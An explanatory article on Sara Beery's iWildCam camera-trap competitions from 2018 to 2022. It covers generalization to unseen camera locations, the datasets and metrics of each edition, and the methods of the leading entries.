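# The iWildCam competitions organized by Sara Beery, 2018 to 2022

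## Why new camera locations are hard, and the first competition in 2018

iWildCam was a yearly public competition in computer vision that ran from 2018 to 2022. Teams trained models on photographs from some wildlife cameras and then had to interpret photographs from others. In the editions from 2018 to 2021 the organizers kept every test camera's location out of the training data. Sara Beery, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) when the series began, organized it with colleagues at Caltech and later at Microsoft and Google. In the first year teams only had to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. Later editions moved to new regions and new species, and then to counting.

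Because of the rule about locations, iWildCam tested how well models handle distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For that reason, researchers with no particular interest in wildlife later included the 2020 data in a benchmark named WILDS.

### Camera traps

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or motion sets it off. Biologists use camera traps to look for endangered species, identify important habitats, follow populations over the years and learn when animals are active. The cameras are cheap, so a single study may use hundreds of them. One trigger usually produces a sequence, a short burst of images about a second apart. About once a month, someone visits each camera to change the batteries and the memory card.

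Someone then has to look at the photographs and label them. In *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019) estimate that their collaborators label around three images a minute and spend close to 500 hours labelling for one project, which comes to some 90,000 images. At some locations, up to 70% of the photographs show no animal, because wind in the trees, a passing car or a hiker set off the camera. Beery (2023) mentions in her thesis, *Where the Wild Things Are*, that the Idaho Department of Fish and Game had fallen five years behind, even with a team of ecologists labelling full time.

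Nobody frames these photographs, and many are hard to read. Beery and her co-authors listed six difficulties:

- poor light, so that the animal barely stands out
- motion blur, which is common at night
- an animal that is small or far away
- bushes or rocks in front of it
- camouflage
- an animal so close that only part of its body is in the picture

When biologists cannot make out what is in a frame, they flip between it and a clearer one from the same sequence, watching for movement. A model that takes one image at a time cannot compare frames this way.

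### Learning the place instead of the animal

During training, a neural network learns to use whatever in the pixels best predicts the labels. Suppose one camera faces a fallen log that raccoons visit every night. Nearly every raccoon in the training set then appears in front of that log, so the network can label the raccoons correctly by recognizing the log. This still works on images the same camera takes a week later, but not on images from a camera over the next ridge, where the log is out of view.

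This mistake is easy to make with camera-trap data for two reasons. Each camera stays in one place, so the same background appears in thousands of photographs. Each location also has its own mix of species, so the background does help predict which species is in a photograph. The mistake is especially likely with rare species, because a species that passed only two cameras is always seen against one of two backgrounds. Wildlife data includes many such species. It has a long tail, meaning that a few common species fill most of the photographs while many others appear only a handful of times.

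Backgrounds cause recognition errors outside ecology too. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal.

Earlier work on camera traps could not have exposed the problem because researchers had trained and tested their models at the same locations. One ensemble (several models whose predictions are combined) had reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million images from the African savanna, but only at cameras that had also supplied its training images. Researchers later called tests at the training locations in-distribution and tests at new locations out-of-distribution.

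The warning is now common. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, says that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

 The controlled measurement behind it dates from the summer of the first competition.

### The experiment behind the series

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* appeared in July 2018, a month after that competition closed. Beery wrote it with Grant Van Horn and her doctoral adviser, Pietro Perona. Their images came from the US Geological Survey and the National Park Service. The full collection, which they named Caltech Camera Traps, had 243,187 images from 140 camera locations. Their experiment used 57,868 images from 20 randomly chosen locations, all in the American Southwest. The labels were "empty" and 15 other classes, some for single species ("coyote") and some for groups ("bird"). Staying within one region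 kept the list of animals the same, so new locations differed mainly in their setting.

They then split the 20 locations. Ten supplied the training data from even-numbered days and the test at seen locations from odd-numbered days. Nine others supplied the test at new locations, and the last was used to choose between versions of a model. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have put different seasons in training and test, and changes in vegetation and animal activity would have distorted the comparison. Training used 13,553 images, the test at seen locations 15,827 and the test at new locations 23,275.

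The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It was tested on whole images and on images cropped to the box around the animal. Sequences were used in two ways. One took the most confident prediction in a burst as the answer for the whole burst. The other, an optimistic upper bound, counted a burst as correct if the model got any frame right. The table gives the share of wrong answers, excluding empty images.

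| | Seen locations | New locations | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, single frames | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Whole images, most confident frame | 17.7% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Whole images, any frame correct | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% |
| Crops, single frames | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Crops, most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |
| Crops, any frame correct | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

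On whole images, the error rate more than doubled at new camera locations. Cropping and using sequences both helped a good deal, but the error rate in every row was still about twice as high at new locations.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), another paper on British wildlife, credits Beery, Van Horn and Perona with showing that same-location tests inflate accuracy, and attributes the inflation largely to repeated backgrounds. The results on cropped images complicate that explanation. Cropping removes most of the background, and the gap between familiar and new locations did shrink, from 22 percentage points to 11. But cropping also means the model doesn't have to find a small animal in a large scene, which helps at all locations, and in relative terms the gap grew. Something besides the background must differ between cameras, possibly lighting, camera type or viewing angle. In one of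 the failures that Beery, Van Horn and Perona illustrate, the model mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon.

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in the mix probably does not explain the drop in accuracy at new locations. Training on more pictures from the same cameras helped little. In supplementary runs on cropped images, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Varying the number of training locations between two and ten also made little difference. The authors expected the gap between familiar and new locations to narrow with many more than ten, but their experiment could not test this.

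They also estimated how much more data new locations require. To reach the same error rate, a class needed about 500 training examples at seen locations and about 10,000 at new ones. It is safe to conclude that new locations require many times more examples, but the factor of twenty is rough and less reliable than the figures in the table. It comes from straight lines fitted to each class's error against its number of examples, and on average the lines explained only about a quarter of the variation (an r² of 0.261). The whole training set held 13,553 images, so 10,000 examples of a single class is at or beyond the far end of the data.

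Models did much better at detection, which means drawing a box around each animal. Detection was scored by average precision, which combines precision, the share of a model's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of the animals that it finds. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. On single frames, two versions of the Faster-RCNN detector scored about 77% at seen locations and 70 to 71% at new ones, an increase in error of roughly 30%. Taking the most confident detection from each sequence raised the scores to about 85% at both seen and new locations, and the increase in error fell to around 5%.

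So a model could find animals at new locations far more reliably than it could identify their species. Beery traces MegaDetector, Microsoft's detector for camera-trap images, to this result. It draws boxes around animals without identifying the species. The 2018 detectors were not ready to replace people, though. When they were set to find 95% of the animals, precision dropped to 1%, or about 99 false boxes for every correct one.

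### The 2018 competition

The first iWildCam competition ran from March to 4 June 2018. Beery organized it with Oisin Mac Aodha, Van Horn and Perona, all at Caltech. It was part of FGVC5, a workshop on fine-grained visual categorization held in Salt Lake City on 22 June alongside CVPR, a major computer vision conference. *The Fifth Workshop on Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* describes such categorization as telling apart species of animals and plants, models of car or styles of architecture. The workshop gave iWildCam an audience of vision researchers. The competition ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests that withholds the test labels, scores the predictions that teams upload and ranks the teams.

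The task was an odd fit for the workshop because it required no fine distinctions. Teams labeled each image "animal" or "empty". The organizers wrote on their iWildCam page that unseen camera locations were the main challenge, and that people and vehicles could also trigger the cameras but did not count as animals. A model that had only learned to detect anything out of place would therefore label those images "animal" by mistake.

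The competition used a somewhat larger version of the Caltech collection, with 292,732 images from 143 locations in the American Southwest. The main suppliers of data were Erin Boydston of the US Geological Survey and Justin Brown of the National Park Service. At three images a minute, one person would need about 1,600 hours to label them all. Biologists at the two agencies had labeled the images, and the organizers estimated that up to 5% of the labels were wrong. The organizers did not clean or balance the images, so teams worked with the same data that a biologist would have to sort.

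The organizers drew the locations at random:

- Training data came from 70 locations and comprised 149,359 images.
- Validation data, for checking a model during development, comprised 17,784 images. It combined a tenth of the data from the training locations with images from 5 new ones.
- Test data came from the remaining 68 locations and comprised 125,589 images.

Their own baseline, an Inception-v3 network much like the one in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, classified 74.1% of the test images correctly.

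Only ten teams took part. Google's *Announcing the 6th Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Workshop* (2019) reports more than 500 teams across all the 2018 workshop's contests. The flagship contest was a species-recognition challenge with over 8,000 categories, according to Google's *Introducing the iNaturalist 2018 Challenge*.

Stefan Schneider won with 93.431%. His entry was an ensemble of five networks built on VGG16, an older and simpler design than the baseline's. Each network took images of a different size (50, 75, 100, 125 or 150 pixels), compared with 299 pixels for the baseline. Schneider trained the networks from scratch rather than pretraining them on ImageNet, and varied the training images by flipping them horizontally and blurring them by different amounts. He also tried AlexNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet, ResNet and networks of his own design, and found that VGG16 performed best.

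Schneider's entry differed from the baseline in architecture, image size, pretraining, augmentation and the number of models, and no experiment separated the effects of these differences. Its tiny images blur away much of the background detail, but nothing in the published account suggests that this explains the entry's success.

The obvious remedy was domain adaptation, a family of methods for carrying a model over from one kind of data to another. Schneider used it to try to remove associations with location from the network, but overall performance did not improve. Beery, Van Horn and Perona adapted a method that trains a network to classify animals while making its internal features useless for guessing which location an image came from. They also saw no gain over the baseline. Two attempts on closely related data are not enough to judge the whole family of methods.

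A score of 93.4% left little room for improvement, since up to 5% of the labels were wrong and even a perfect model might have scored only about 95%. The score was calculated on half of the test images, which Kaggle chose at random for the final ranking. If Kaggle chose them image by image, the two halves shared camera locations, and a team that tuned its model to the public ranking was partly tuning it to the locations used for the final ranking.

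The competition's larger limitation was its lack of a same-location control. The organizers published no score for Schneider's winning ensemble on unseen images from the 70 training locations. Its 93.4% therefore shows that a model could separate animals from empty frames quite well at new cameras, but not how much performance it lost by moving to them. The score also can't be compared with the 41% error on whole images in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where the model had to name the animal. Deciding whether an animal is present is closer to detection, which also generalized well to new locations in that experiment.

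*Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) provides the missing comparison between training locations and new ones, though for a different task and dataset. Its first author is also named Stefan Schneider and was then at the University of Guelph. The study used 47,279 images of 55 animal species from 36 locations, provided by Parks Canada. Its best network identified the species correctly in 95.6% of images from locations it had trained on and 68.7% of images from new locations.

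Many researchers still leave this comparison out. Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps and found that only 62% tested a system beyond its training data, a share that has not changed since 2020. The measured losses ranged from six points to nearly seventy. Because the articles used different tasks and metrics, this range is little help in predicting how much any one system will lose, but it does show that a system's same-location score is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

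### Accuracy and macro F1

The 2018 competition ranked models by accuracy, the share of images they label correctly. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can be misleading when one class dominates. Suppose that out of 100 images, 70 are empty, 20 show deer and 10 show foxes. A model that always answers "empty" would be 70% accurate without finding any animals. If the test set had the same share of empty images, the competition's baseline of 74.1% would be only 4.1 percentage points higher.

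Macro F1 is harder to satisfy in this way. For each class one computes the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The overall score is the average of the class scores, so every class has equal weight. In the example, the model's precision on "empty" is 0.70 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.82. It never predicts "deer" or "fox", so both score 0. The average of 0.82, 0 and 0 is about 0.27.

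The two measures also differ for better models. Suppose a model gets every empty frame and every deer right but calls all ten foxes deer. Its accuracy is 90%, but its macro F1 is only 0.6, the average of F1 scores of 1 for "empty", 0.8 for "deer" and 0 for "fox". This sensitivity to rare species also makes macro F1 noisy, because with ten foxes in the test set, one misclassified fox changes the recall for foxes by ten percentage points.

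The 2018 competition had only two classes, so accuracy was a tolerable metric. In 2019 the organizers asked entrants to identify species and used test cameras in a new region. They also changed the metric to macro F1, because Beery wanted rare classes to count for more than their share of the photographs.

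## 2019 and 2020: new regions, new species and added kinds of data

In 2019 the organizers moved the test from the American Southwest to Idaho. Teams trained their models on the Caltech photographs from the Southwest, this time with species labels, and then had to name the animals in 153,730 photographs from 100 camera locations in Idaho. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game supplied the test photographs and their labels. Beery ran the competition with Dan Morris of Microsoft from 18 March to 7 June. It drew 336 teams, up from ten the year before.

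### Animals missing from the training photographs

Beery, Morris and Perona (2019), in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, list the classes in each region:

- Southwest (training): deer, mountain lion and empty, plus bobcat, coyote, fox, raccoon, skunk, opossum, rabbit, squirrel, rodent, cat and dog
- Idaho (test): deer, mountain lion and empty, plus moose, elk, pronghorn, wolf and black bear

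Only three of the eight Idaho classes (deer, mountain lion and empty) also occur in the training photographs, so a network trained on those photographs alone has no output for the other five, such as moose. Researchers call this an open-set problem. If macro F1 is an average over the eight Idaho classes, such a network could score at most 3/8, or 0.375, even if it classified the three shared classes perfectly.

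The organizers offered two other sources of training images to fill the gap. One was iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of plants and animals and identify them together. The organizers looked up which mammals might live in Idaho and collected photographs of them from the 2017 and 2018 iNaturalist competitions. The other was TrapCam-AirSim, a Microsoft simulator that scatters trees, rocks and animals over a virtual landscape and renders images of it. Both could supply missing species, but each introduced its own distribution shift. For example, people chose and framed the iNaturalist photographs, whereas a camera trap may capture only part of an animal in the dark.

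The organizers' baseline, an Inception-ResNet-V2 network that took whole images, used iNaturalist but not the simulator. On the Idaho data, it reached 27.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.125. With eight classes, a model with a perfect F1 on one class and zero on the other seven would get the same macro F1.

Camera locations, region and species all changed between training and test. The organizers published no score for a model trained at some Idaho locations and tested at others, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from each change. They provided no validation set, and the rules let teams run a detector or a clustering algorithm over the Idaho images but not label them by hand. Teams therefore had little besides the public Kaggle ranking to judge which of their models would work in Idaho.

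### What helped in Idaho

The organizers supplied a Microsoft animal detector and its 100 most confident boxes for every image. In 2020 they supplied a detector of the same design, a Faster-RCNN, under the name MegaDetector. Version 3 marks animals and people, and version 4 also marks vehicles. Each box comes with a confidence score, and the user chooses the minimum score for keeping a box. Raising this minimum leaves fewer false boxes but misses more animals that are hard to see. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows an example of a false box around part of a plant. With a detector, a team can first find the animal and then classify only the crop around it.

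Neither the 2019 dataset paper nor Beery's thesis gives the winner's method or score. The best-documented entry, from a team at Peking University, came seventh. Wu, Abuduweili and Tao (2019) describe it in *Efficient Method for Categorize Animals in the Wild*. They found each animal with a Faster-RCNN detector and trained classifiers on the crops. To keep the classifiers from fitting the Southwest too closely, they rotated and blurred the training crops, masked out random squares and blended pairs of images together with their labels. They also turned some crops gray, because many night photographs have no color. Three networks classified three versions of each test image (original, contrast-enhanced and gray), and the team averaged the nine predictions.

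This ensemble scored 0.228. The best single network scored 0.225, so averaging added very little. EfficientNet-B0 also beat the larger EfficientNet-B3 on all three versions of the images.

*Animal classification from trap cameras* describes a second entry, from Graz University of Technology. Spataru, Hussain and Lvov combined ten models by majority vote and finished 22nd. The table compares both teams' results with the baseline.

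| Entry | Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers | Whole images, one network | 0.125 |
| Seventh place | Whole images, ensemble, balanced classes | 0.121 |
| Seventh place | Whole images, ensemble | 0.132 |
| Seventh place | Separate model for rare species | 0.154 |
| Seventh place | Crops, best single network | 0.225 |
| Seventh place | Crops, ensemble | 0.228 |
| 22nd place | Plain majority vote | 0.106 |
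| 22nd place | Majority vote with two correction rules | 0.159 |

Cropping probably explains much of the rise from 0.132 to 0.228, but the Peking team used different networks for whole images and for crops, so the change of network may explain some of it. Balancing the classes, a standard remedy for a long tail, lowered the score. Wu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that balancing moved the mix of species in training further from the mix in Idaho.

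The team's attempt to treat rare species separately did not work well either. One network sorted images into common classes and two groups of rare ones, and a second network identified the species within a group. At first the system never classified an image as empty, so the team added a third network to decide whether an image was empty.

The Graz team gained most from a rule it applied to its models' votes. The models kept labeling deer as "dog" or "coyote", so the team changed every dog or coyote vote to deer, which alone raised the score from 0.106 to 0.152. A second rule, accepting "empty" only when at least six of the ten models agreed, raised it from 0.106 to 0.116 on its own. The deer rule did not make the networks better at recognizing deer. The team had noticed during its experiments that the test set had a different mix of animals, and it corrected the answers to match. A biologist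 who knows which species live in an area could reasonably do the same, but the higher score is weak evidence of how well the networks generalized.

### Adding simulated deer

Neither team reports using the simulated images. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues at Caltech and Microsoft separately tested training with simulated images on deer, a species that was rare in the training data but not absent. They reused the 20 Caltech locations from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where only 44 of the training images show deer. The original test set for new locations had no deer, so they added about 16,000 images from 65 more locations, including about 6,000 with deer. They classified cropped images, and they removed all animals from the ImageNet pretraining data so that the network would not have already learned to recognize deer.

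They then added simulated deer to the training set, from five images up to 1.4 million. At new locations:

- Five simulated images cut the error on deer by 10%.
- 100,000 cut it by 39%, while the average error on other species rose by less than 0.5%.
- 1.4 million cut it by 88%, but the average error on other species rose by 13%.

With 1.4 million simulated deer images in the training set, and only 2,514 images of the next largest class, opossum, the network began to label other animals as deer too often. Much of the last improvement on deer therefore came at the expense of accuracy on other animals, and 100,000 simulated images gave a better balance.

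The simulated images made deer recognition worse at familiar locations. Deer return to the same spots, and almost every deer in that test closely resembled one in the 44 training images, so a network could do well by memorizing those images. Adding simulated deer forced the network to learn a more varied representation of deer.

Other experiments in the study support this. Repeating the 44 real images until they numbered 100,000 gave worse results than leaving the training set unchanged, because the network fitted those images even more closely. Pasting cutouts of the same 44 deer onto empty camera-trap photographs helped a great deal. This added only new backgrounds, which suggests that the network had been associating the deer with their surroundings. However, some of the empty photographs came from the test locations, which gave this method an advantage over purely simulated scenes. Combining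 50,000 pasted deer with 50,000 simulated ones gave the best result, reducing the error on deer at new locations by 54%, to 36%.

Beery and colleagues varied the pose, lighting and model of the simulated deer. Each change had some effect, but adding night scenes had the largest. About half of the real deer photographs were taken at night.

These are good results for a species with a few dozen real photographs. They don't show whether simulation would have helped the Idaho entries, which had no camera-trap photographs of moose or wolves to start from. Even after training, the network's internal features for most simulated deer remained separate from those for real deer.

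### The 2020 data

For the 2020 competition, the Wildlife Conservation Society supplied photographs of 276 species from 552 camera locations in 12 countries around the world, along with expert labels. The training set had 217,959 images from 441 locations, and the test set had 62,894 images from the other 111 (Beery, Cole and Gjoka, 2020, *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset*). About half of the images showed no animals.

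This problem was easier than the Idaho one in one respect, because the organizers removed every image of a species that occurred only at test locations, so every species in the test set also appeared in the training set. The test cameras were new, but they came from the same worldwide pool as the training cameras. The difficulty now came from the number of species and their long-tailed distribution, which ranged from the common African giant pouched rat to the rare Indonesian mountain weasel.

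Before reusing the 2020 data in 2021, Beery and colleagues removed images that were corrupted, mislabeled or filed under ambiguous categories such as "start". The 2021 dataset had about 17,000 fewer images and 206 species, down from 276. Scores from 2020 therefore include some errors that no model could have avoided.

*Announcing the iWildCam 2020 Camera Trap Kaggle Competition!* (2020) presents the year's main question as whether other kinds of data could help at new locations, and the organizers supplied two kinds.

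The first was a set of 13,051 iNaturalist photographs. These were usually sharper than the camera-trap images and showed more of the animal, but they covered only 75 classes, so most of the 276 species had no photographs in the set.

The second was satellite imagery from Landsat 8, which photographs each part of the Earth every 16 days. For each camera location, teams received a series of square patches, 6 km on a side and 200 by 200 pixels, so that one pixel spans 30 meters. Every patch had 11 layers:

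- Nine spectral bands recorded light from ultra-blue through the visible colors to infrared.
- One quality band labeled each pixel as clear, water, cloud or cloud shadow.
- A second quality band marked pixels where the sensor had saturated.

Each location has between 39 and 406 patches from 2013 to 2019, with a median of 147, according to the competition description on WILDLABS, an online forum for conservation technology. The organizers shifted the coordinates before cutting out the patches because the exact position of a camera trap is sensitive. The shift matters little because each patch shows the wider landscape around a camera. A model might still learn from that landscape, for example, that an animal of the open plains is unlikely in dense forest.

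### The baseline and its loss function

The organizers' own 2020 model ignored both extras. It was an Inception-v3 network trained from scratch on the camera-trap images. To give rare species more influence, they used a class-balanced loss. A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as it assigns less probability to the correct answer. The class-balanced version multiplies the loss for each image by a weight that depends on how many training images its class has:

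weight = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

Here n is the number of images in the class and β is a setting between 0 and 1. At β = 0, every image has a weight of 1. As β approaches 1, the weight approaches 1/n, which would give all classes the same total influence. The organizers chose β = 0.9.

| Images in the class | Weight of each image | Total weight of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 1.54 |
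| 1,000 | 0.100 | 100 |

The weight per image falls by a factor of 6.5 as a class grows from one image to ten, but only by about a third from ten to 1,000. It hardly changes beyond roughly 50 images, so an image of a species with 50 photographs gets nearly the same weight as one of a species with 50,000. A class of 1,000 images therefore still has 65 times the total weight of a class of ten. With β = 0.999, the weights for one, ten and 1,000 images would have been 1, 0.100 and 0.0016, a much stronger correction. It is unclear whether that would have helped, given how balancing affected the Peking team's score in 2019.

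The baseline reached an accuracy of 62% and, according to the organizers, a macro F1 of 0.62. The macro F1 looks doubtful because a plain network would rarely do as well on the average species as on the average image when many species have only a few photographs. The organizers may have mistakenly reported F1 computed over all images pooled together, which always equals accuracy if each image has one label and one prediction. The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds if half of the test images were empty, since a model that always answered "empty" would then have scored about 50%.

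### Blending whole images and crops

Beery counts 121 participating teams in 2020, while entrants cite a ranking of 126. The winner was Megvii Research Nanjing, part of the Chinese AI company Megvii. Cunha, Colonna and dos Santos (2026), in *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels*, who adopted the method for their own entry a year later, describe how it combined four predictions for each image:

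0.15 × whole image + 0.15 × mirrored whole image + 0.35 × crop + 0.35 × mirrored crop

Suppose the model for whole images gives "zebra" a probability of 0.40, and 0.50 when the image is mirrored, while the model for crops gives 0.80 and 0.90. The blended probability is then 0.06 + 0.075 + 0.28 + 0.315 = 0.73. The crops carry 70% of the weight, but Cunha and colleagues explain that whole images work better for herds, since a crop around one animal leaves out the rest of the group. The whole image can also be used when the detector misses the animal.

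The organizers' dataset papers and Beery's thesis do not give the winning entry's accuracy, but it must have been at least 78%. *Classifying animals on camera traps using deep learning* (2020), a blog post, describes a simpler system that reached that score on Kaggle's final ranking and placed tenth out of 126. The system used small images of 128 by 128 pixels and two ResNet50 networks, one for whole images and one for crops. The whole-image network scored 68% alone. The full system weighted the two networks 0.3 to 0.7, grouped the images into sequences by place and time, and gave every image in a sequence the most common answer.

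According to the post, the ten-point gain came from combining the two networks, but the vote within sequences may also have contributed, and the post gives no separate score for it. The post's weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are the same as those used by Megvii, the winner. This is weak evidence that these values are the best, because the post appeared in October 2020, more than four months after the competition closed, and its author may have taken them from Megvii.

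### Satellite data in the leading entries

No documented leading entry benefited from the satellite images. Megvii's blend, as Cunha and colleagues describe it, used four weights that add up to 1, all applied to predictions from camera-trap photographs. The tenth-place system used no satellite data either. The organizers' baseline also left out the satellite images, so teams had no reference score to show how much the images might help.

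Neither account describes an attempt to use the satellite data, so it might still help. But it could be difficult to use, because the training set had many thousands of photographs from only 441 locations. A network could learn to recognize each location's satellite patches, just as it can learn to recognize a fallen log in front of a camera. It would then associate species with particular places instead of kinds of habitat, and those associations would be useless at the 111 test locations.

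SpeciesNet, a later system, uses geography more simply. It was trained on more than 65 million images and combines a detector with a species classifier, and it can use geographic information in its final prediction, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

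## 2021 and 2022: counting animals across a burst of images

In the last two editions, the organizers turned to counting. In 2021, teams had to name the species in each image sequence and count the individuals that passed the camera, while in 2022 they only had to count the individuals.

### Why ecologists need counts

A list of the species seen at each camera is enough to model how many species live in an area or where a given species occurs, but not to estimate abundance (the size of a population in an area) or density (how that population is spread over the area). Mark-recapture, a common way to estimate population size, depends on recognizing individual animals when they reappear. Software is getting better at this for boldly marked animals such as zebras, but Beery and colleagues point out that even people cannot tell individuals of many other species apart. Ecologists have therefore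 developed models that estimate abundance from the number of individuals each camera records in a short window of time. These models need a count for every burst of images, which most public camera-trap collections lack.

A detector can count the animals in a single frame by counting the boxes it draws. Counting them across a burst is harder, because one animal may appear in several frames while others come and go. The organizers illustrate this on the competition's page, iWildCam (2021), with three frames taken one second apart, which show three, five and four gazelles. The total is 12 if no gazelle appears twice, but only 5 if every gazelle in the first and third frames is also in the second. If one of the four in the last frame was not in the earlier frames, the total is at least 6. The number of boxes in each frame is not enough to determine which total is correct.

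Beery and colleagues show the same problem in a real sequence of baboons. MegaDetector boxed every animal correctly, and the classifier correctly labeled them all as baboons. The second and third frames each contain five baboons, but one left and another arrived between the two frames, so the correct count is six. People work this out from where the animals stand, where they could have moved and what they look like. Ordinary tracking software relies heavily on an animal's box overlapping its box in the previous frame, but at one frame a second, an animal can easily cross half the picture between frames.

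### The 2021 data

The 2021 competition ran from 10 March to 28 May. Beery organized it with Arushi Agarwal and Elijah Cole of Caltech and Vighnesh Birodkar of Google. It used a cleaned version of the 2020 photographs from the Wildlife Conservation Society, with 206 species. The training set had 203,314 images from 323 camera locations, and the test set had 60,214 images from 91 other locations.

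The training images had species labels but no counts. The organizers left counts out hoping that teams would develop methods that learn to count without them, since ecologists with unlabeled archives wouldn't have counts either. Centaur Labs, a labeling company, provided the counts for the test set. Between 3 and 30 people scrolled through each sequence, with more people viewing those that caused disagreement. The final count was a majority vote, weighted by each annotator's performance on sequences that experts had labeled. Experts handled the sequences with several species.

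Teams could again train on iNaturalist photographs and Landsat imagery, according to WILDLABS's *Kaggle Competition* (2021). To make the satellite data easier to use, the organizers ran the visible-color layers through a ResNet-50 network and supplied the resulting features. They also released coordinates for most of the cameras, each shifted at random by up to 1 km. The Wildlife Conservation Society asked them to withhold coordinates for the remaining cameras, which were all in one country.

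Another addition was DeepMAC, a model that outlines the object inside a box. The outline separates an animal from the surrounding grass and from overlapping animals, which might help match individuals between frames. But DeepMAC produces an outline for every box it receives, so a false box from MegaDetector leads to a false outline.

### How the organizers scored counts

Each entry was a table of predicted counts, with one row for each sequence and one column for each species. The organizers scored it by the mean columnwise root-mean-squared error, or MCRMSE:

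MCRMSE = (1/m) Σⱼ √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the predicted number of animals of species j in sequence i, yᵢⱼ is the true number, n is the number of sequences and m is the number of species. The error for each species is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true counts across all sequences. The score is the average of these errors over all species, and lower is better.

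Suppose there are 100 sequences and two species, weasels and mongooses, and the only animal is one weasel. A model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of √(1/100) = 0.1 for weasels and 0 for mongooses, which averages to a score of 0.05. A model that finds the animal and counts it correctly but calls it a mongoose has an error of 0.1 for both species, so it scores 0.1, which is twice as bad.

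Predicting zero is also safe because most true counts are zero. About half of the images are empty, and a sequence with animals usually contains only one of the 206 species. Beery and colleagues also offer a version of the score that sums the errors instead of averaging them. Predicting all zeros scored 844.73 on that version, or about 4.1 per species. A species contributes that much if it appears in only 17 test sequences, with one animal in each, and the model misses it every time (√17 ≈ 4.1).

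Because the formula squares each error, miscounting a herd weighs heavily. Missing ten animals in one sequence adds as much to the squared error as missing one animal in each of 100 sequences. The root is taken separately for each species, so the first mistake for a species raises the error most, and a model is penalized heavily for predicting a rare species that is not there. In the summed version, one false animal raises the error for a species without other mistakes from 0 to 1. If the squared errors for a species already add up to 100, one more false animal raises its error only from 10 to about 10.05.

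The organizers tested three simple counting rules, each with two sets of species predictions, one from their own 2020 baseline and one from Megvii's winning 2020 entry. For the two rules that used boxes, they kept only MegaDetector boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Counting rule | With the 2020 baseline's species | With Megvii's species |
|---|---|---|
| Most boxes in any one frame | 0.05890 | 0.03720 |
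| Boxes added up over all frames | 0.17550 | 0.19897 |
| One animal for each species predicted | 0.04061 | 0.03593 |
| Zero everywhere | 0.03938 | 0.03938 |

Adding up the boxes produced more than four times the error of predicting all zeros. With the weaker classifier, the other two rules also did worse than all zeros. With Megvii's predictions, they did slightly better than all zeros, and assuming a single animal worked better than counting the boxes. This is probably partly because misidentifying a species adds more error when the predicted count is higher. If a model mistakes five impalas for gazelles, reporting five gazelles adds a squared error of 25 to the gazelle column, while reporting one adds only 1.

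So a team could improve its score a good deal by identifying species better or predicting counts closer to zero, without getting better at counting.

### The winning entry

Forty-two teams entered. The winners were Fagner Cunha, Juan Colonna and Eulanda dos Santos of the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil, who did not publish their method in full until September 2026. The method, which they call MaxBoxCount, uses the first rule in the table, so the count for a sequence is the number of boxes in the frame that has the most. The team mainly improved the species classifier.

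Cunha and colleagues, who won in 2021, trained two EfficientNet-B2 networks, one on whole images and one on square crops around MegaDetector's boxes. Every box with a confidence of at least 0.6 became a separate training example with the label of its image. If an image had no such box, the crop network trained on the whole image. Both networks learned only from camera-trap photographs, not from the iNaturalist images or satellite data that the organizers had been supplying since 2020.

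To help with rare species, the team used a method called Balanced Group Softmax. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, which turns its raw scores for all classes into probabilities that add up to 1. Every class competes with every other, and during training a species with thousands of images keeps pushing down the scores of one with a handful. Balanced Group Softmax divides the classes by their number of training images and gives each group its own softmax. The team used four groups:

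- fewer than 10 images
- 10 to 99
- 100 to 999
- 1,000 or more

A species with 50 photographs is then scored only against species that have between 10 and 99. Each group also has an "others" class for images that belong outside it, and the team limited how many of those the network saw so that they would not overwhelm the group. A separate softmax separates animals from background. To classify an image, the method compares the scores from all groups, ignoring "others", and picks the class with the highest score. These scores no longer add up to 1.

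The team first trained each network on images of 260 by 260 pixels and then briefly adjusted its last layers at 380 by 380. The second step corrects for random cropping, which makes objects look larger during training than in the test images. They added Balanced Group Softmax at the end, with the rest of the network frozen. They chose their settings on a validation set of held-out camera locations, to imitate the shift to new cameras, and then retrained on all the data.

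For each test image, they used Megvii's blend of the whole image, a crop and mirrored copies, taking the crop from the most confident box. They then averaged the predictions over all non-empty frames and assigned the top species to the whole sequence. They counted animals using boxes with a confidence above 0.8.

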